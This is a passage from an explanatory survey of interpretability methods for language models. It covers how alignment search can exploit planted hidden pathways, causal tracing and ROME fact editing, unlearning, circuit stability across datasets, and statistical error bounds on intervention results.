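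Alignment search tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. In one small language model, a learned direction in the last state before the output moved the answer to a film review three times as far as replacing the whole state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the search to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared in fourteen models. So a larger effect isn't by itself better evidence that a direction carries the concept. Patching the whole state needs no training, so its effect is easy to report beside any learned result. But a direction whose effect doesn't exceed that of the whole state could still work through a hidden pathway, since h₁ + h₂ has exactly the same effect as the whole state.

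### Pathways planted on purpose

In a real model nobody knows which interventions succeed for the wrong reason, so it is hard to tell which warning signs work. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to four language models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway is a set of 24 units in a later layer. Each unit's threshold is slightly above the highest value the unit reaches on any test prompt, so the units stay inactive and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes the model beyond its usual states can activate them.

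The models had to choose between "are" and "is" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. Each time an intervention produced the right answer, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer flipped back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

The distance between the altered state and the nearest natural ones is the obvious warning sign, but it did not reliably identify interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Each distance measure's score is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither of the two measures scored above 0.62 on any task, and on the pronoun task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes on that task were usually closer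 to natural states than the genuine ones, probably because a hidden pathway lets a small change to the state alter the answer.

Their alternative reruns the intervention while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway made individual neurons leave their ranges. Liu and Chen treat these results as a basic check that the test works, since it is built to detect exactly this.

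The harder case is a pathway that spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so that only the combination is unnatural. In this case, the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones scored 0.73 to 0.85 on most of the tasks, but it was no better than guessing on Qwen's pronoun task (0.48) and only slightly better than guessing on GPT-2's (0.57).

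Alignment search often found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when individual neurons left their ranges, 81 to 100 per cent of the search's successes depended mostly on those pathways. For GPT-2 on "is" and "are", the share was 7 per cent or less, perhaps because the model's own signal for number is strong there. A high score from an alignment search is therefore poor evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier hidden pathway exists.

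### How often it happens in unmodified models

These results don't show that such routes are common. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. Liu and Chen also barred alignment search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, to push it toward other directions. In the larger Pythia model, when they barred only a few directions, the search still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of those successes relied on neurons outside their natural ranges.

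Qwen was the exception. When the barred search worked on the last word's position, about 30 per cent of its successes with "is" and "are" (49 of 154 in one setting and 47 of 155 in another) depended on neurons that the intervention pushed outside their usual ranges, though these neurons are also active in ordinary runs. Copying a whole state at the same position produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call the cases candidates, because there are no planted pathways to check them against and because holding neurons in range can itself disturb later layers.

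The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways that involve individual neurons leaving their ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same measurement detected 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes of that kind, but at most 2.6 per cent when only the combination of neuron values was unnatural. Real models could contain many pathways that depend on unnatural combinations and that this survey missed. The survey also covered only neurons at the last word's position, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention heads.

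### Keeping the state natural

One remedy is to make the search itself prefer natural states. Grant and colleagues do this by collecting natural states that already have the values the intervention is supposed to produce, and averaging them. They then add a penalty for the distance between the altered state and that average:

Total loss = loss on the answer + ε × distance from the natural average

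The number ε sets how strongly the distance is penalized. In a model with 7 billion weights, small values of ε brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. But the penalty applies to harmless and pernicious differences alike, and the average of several natural states may not be natural itself. Caution is also needed because the interventions that worked through the planted pathways were often the closest to natural states.

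Liu and Chen instead tried penalising unnatural activity in the later layers. They tested this on GPT-2's pronoun task, with planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. The penalty cut the share of successes that depended mostly on planted pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent. The search still succeeded 87 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 94 to 98 per cent without the penalty.

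The penalty worked only when the search could reach the model's own mechanism. When Liu and Chen excluded the directions that carry the real signal, the penalty made the search succeed less often, but at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still depended on the planted pathways. A researcher who applies the penalty while looking in the wrong part of a network can still get a convincing result.

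## Whether findings hold for new inputs and support control

An experimenter who patches a component on a thousand prompts learns what it does on those prompts. Some researchers are content with that, while others think the result is worth little unless it also predicts what happens on new prompts and shows an engineer where to change the model. On Woodward's account, a causal relationship has to hold under some range of interventions, but not necessarily in every situation that someone cares about. So a finding can be true of the cases tested and useless elsewhere. Researchers have argued about this most directly in work on how language models recall facts.

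### Tracing a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, *causal tracing*, is a form of denoising. They ran the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that it usually failed to predict "Seattle". The *tracing effect* of an activation is how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers when that activation is restored to its original value in the noisy run.

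Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Near that position, the banks of neurons had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. Meng and colleagues proposed that the banks of neurons in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the sentence.

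They tested this by editing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats part of a bank of neurons as a lookup table, in which a matrix W turns a key vector k (the subject) into a value vector v (what the model knows about it). An edit adds a change Δ to the matrix so that the same key produces a new value v*:

(W + Δ)k = v*

ROME searches for a v* that makes the model give the new answer, then chooses Δ to disturb other keys as little as possible. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it didn't start describing the physicist Robert Millikan as a doctor. Across 7,500 edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts when they were made in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where tracing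 had also found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Editing somewhere else

That agreement was between averages. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, recalls correctly. For many of these facts, tracing picked out a layer outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor usually edit. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work better on the facts that tracing places there.

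The tracing effect did not predict edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem, because ROME achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation to explain, and "choice of layer" may mostly have meant avoiding the last one. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 points. The link was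 clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, which is nearly the tracing experiment itself, but even then tracing added only about 3 points.

Hase and colleagues prefer to say that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing measures which activations carry the information, while editing requires a place where a change will alter the answer. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute, even if the fact doesn't normally come from that layer. Another reading is that tracing failed, because a method for finding where a fact is stored should also help someone erase it.

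I find the second reading more convincing. But if tracing and editing address different questions, a successful edit doesn't confirm a tracing result either, and researchers had often used edits for that purpose.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that the evidence from an edit can be weak. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by steering those heads. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that steering the chosen heads worked much better than steering 16 random ones. They then replaced the standard steering vectors with edits optimised for whichever heads they were editing. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as retraining across the whole model, but editing random heads often did too.

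Editing sixteen heads at once may allow too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch tried editing single heads. Of the 24 they drew at random, 5 worked as well as the full retraining, and none of the five had a high probe score. At most one of them could be the single location of truthfulness, if there is one. The result isn't direct evidence against causal tracing, because the original heads were chosen with probes. Those heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, and an optimised edit might work by pushing the model into an unnatural state. But anyone who reports that editing a location changed the behaviour also has to report how well the best edit elsewhere works.

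### Overwriting and erasing

An edit can change a model's answer without removing the old fact, and whether the edit's location matters may depend on which of the two is the goal. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that methods such as causal tracing tend to find the parts of the model that turn a fact into an answer, because those parts affect the output most directly. If an edit changes only those parts, the fact remains in the model and could still be used through another route.

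They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. They trained probes to read the sports of 1,567 athletes from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. Where probes weren't practical, they used path patching twice, first to find the parts that write the answer and then to find the banks of neurons that supply them. They edited three models with between 7 and 9 billion weights to give 16 or 64 athletes the wrong sport, then tested them with multiple-choice questions about the sport, a format the edits had not used. Only the edits to the retrieval layers carried over to any meaningful degree, with an accuracy more than 40 points above the other methods'.

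Guo and colleagues ran a harder test based on relearning. They retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether accuracy on the other half recovered. Up to 63 per cent of the lost accuracy returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the retrieval layers. This is good evidence that the edits guided by causal tracing had mostly hidden the facts, but it comes from only one task. Relearning was too easy to tell the methods apart when they edited every athlete in a sport at once, and too hard on a broader set of facts.

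Nobody knew where those models stored the facts, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They further trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, on personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split the people into six groups and let the text about each group change only that group's own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then used existing methods to try to remove the facts about some of the people, and checked which weights the methods changed.

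The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they were highly imprecise about which weights to change, and attacks could recover the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple method the correct weights, it erased the details thoroughly and resisted the attacks. Knowing which weights hold the details therefore helps to erase them. However, ordinary training doesn't confine a person's phone number to a randomly scattered set of weights, and the experiment doesn't show how to find the right weights in a model that hasn't been prepared this way.

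Even an edit in a good location can fail when the model reaches its answer by a different path. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Causal tracing identified the same location as in models that write from left to right, the early-to-middle banks of neurons at the end of the subject's name, but the effect was weaker and more spread out. The best range of layers to edit overlapped with the traced range but wasn't identical to it, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits in them.

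Park and Jo found that one-token answers were easy to edit, but success fell sharply as answers got longer. To make a model answer that Lionel Messi plays for "Inter Miami", they had optimised the edit with both words blank. In use, the model fills in one word first, then has to predict the other from a half-finished answer, which the optimisation hadn't covered. Including half-finished answers in the optimisation fixed much of the problem. It could easily have been missed with the usual set of test facts, because about 98 per cent of the answers in that set are a single token for one of the main models they studied.

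### The same search, a different circuit

A researcher can test more directly whether a circuit holds for new inputs, by running the search again on other prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with 1 billion weights, using fast gradient-based searches. The tasks were the sentences about Mary and John, subject-verb agreement, and the completion of dates such as "from 1517 to 15".

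They measured the overlap between two circuits with the *Jaccard index*:

J = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

If two circuits have ten connections each and share seven, the index is 7/13, or 0.54. The averages over all the models and tasks were:

| What changed between searches | Average overlap | How often the circuit's answer differed from the model's |
|---|---|---|
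| Prompts redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| The wording of the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the original prompts changes the circuit more than using new ones does. Resampling picks prompts at random with repeats allowed, so each new set leaves out about a third of the originals and behaves like a smaller dataset. The low figure therefore probably reflects the effect of small samples more than the effect of new situations. The Llama circuits also varied more than GPT-2's, which is discouraging for applying these searches to much larger models.

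Changing the search settings could alter the circuit far more. On the date task in instruction-tuned Llama, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave one of 28. The two shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet each circuit's output differed from the model's on roughly a fifth of the prompts, so their performance gave no reason to prefer either one.

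On the sentences about Mary and John, the lowest overlap in that model was 0.071, or one shared connection out of 14. All the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of the prompts. This makes the low overlap less worrying, since there is no reason to expect bad circuits to resemble one another.

Some of the instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, a connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. We should expect some variation, since a part's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the uncertainty in the mean to about 5 per cent. The gradient estimates were noisier, often varying by more than their average.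 Because the search must then either include or exclude each connection, small errors can change the result for borderline connections.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline connections may account for some of the changes, and that their index weights all connections equally, regardless of importance. The circuit could therefore still have a stable core. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. The 0.561 in the table is well below that. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims for a stronger result, a guarantee that a search will return the same circuit after any change to the dataset below a set size.

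### Putting error bounds on a claim

A search for circuits returns a list of parts, but most claims about interventions come down to a number, such as the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Asiaee offers a way to say how far that number might be from the truth. The researcher first has to state which inputs the claim covers, which interventions, and how to score each run between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over all of those inputs and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of runs n in advance, the measured average will, with 95 per cent probability, be within this distance of the target:

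√(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 runs the margin is 0.043. But researchers tend to look at the results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, which the formula doesn't allow for. Each look gives them another chance to stop on a result that is temporarily impressive by chance. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the 5 per cent risk of error among all the possible stopping points, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent however often anyone looks. This increases the margin at 1,000 runs to 0.095.

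A second correction wins most of that back by treating the evaluation as a series of bets. For every possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one pound and bets that m is wrong. After n runs with scores Y₁ to Yₙ, the gambler has

K = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Yₙ − m))

where each stake λ depends only on earlier runs. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler *ever* reaches 20 pounds is at most 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore rule out any m whose gambler gets there. When the scores hardly vary, wrong values lose quickly, and in Asiaee's experiments this method needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler one.

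Researchers also like to run more of the interventions that seem to break their explanation. Asiaee allows this if they reweight the results. Suppose a kind of intervention makes up 10 per cent of the stated target but 40 per cent of the runs. Each of those runs then gets a weight of one quarter, and the weighted average still estimates the result for the original target. Someone who tests many components and reports the best one needs a further correction, because the largest of many noisy results is usually too high.

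On the sentences about Mary and John, Asiaee restored sets of 3 to 13 heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small. Each set recovered between 95.9 and 97.2 per cent of the original logit difference, on a score limited to between 0 and 100 per cent. The betting method needed only 110 runs to establish that the three name movers recover at least 90 per cent. But restoring the name movers also restores what the earlier heads had passed to them, so a researcher could bound this score as tightly as possible and still miss most of the circuit.

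The bound also applies only to the interventions the researcher specified. Asiaee simplified a network that reads handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer, then swapped activations between images to test whether the original and simplified networks still agreed. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each neuron had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent, and a paper could honestly report either figure.

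Asiaee recommends reporting results for weak and strong interventions together, and says the method can't establish whether an explanation captures the real causal structure. The method's results also don't extend to inputs outside the stated set. For example, a bound from templated sentences about Mary and John doesn't cover a long conversation that uses the same names, even with more runs on the templates.
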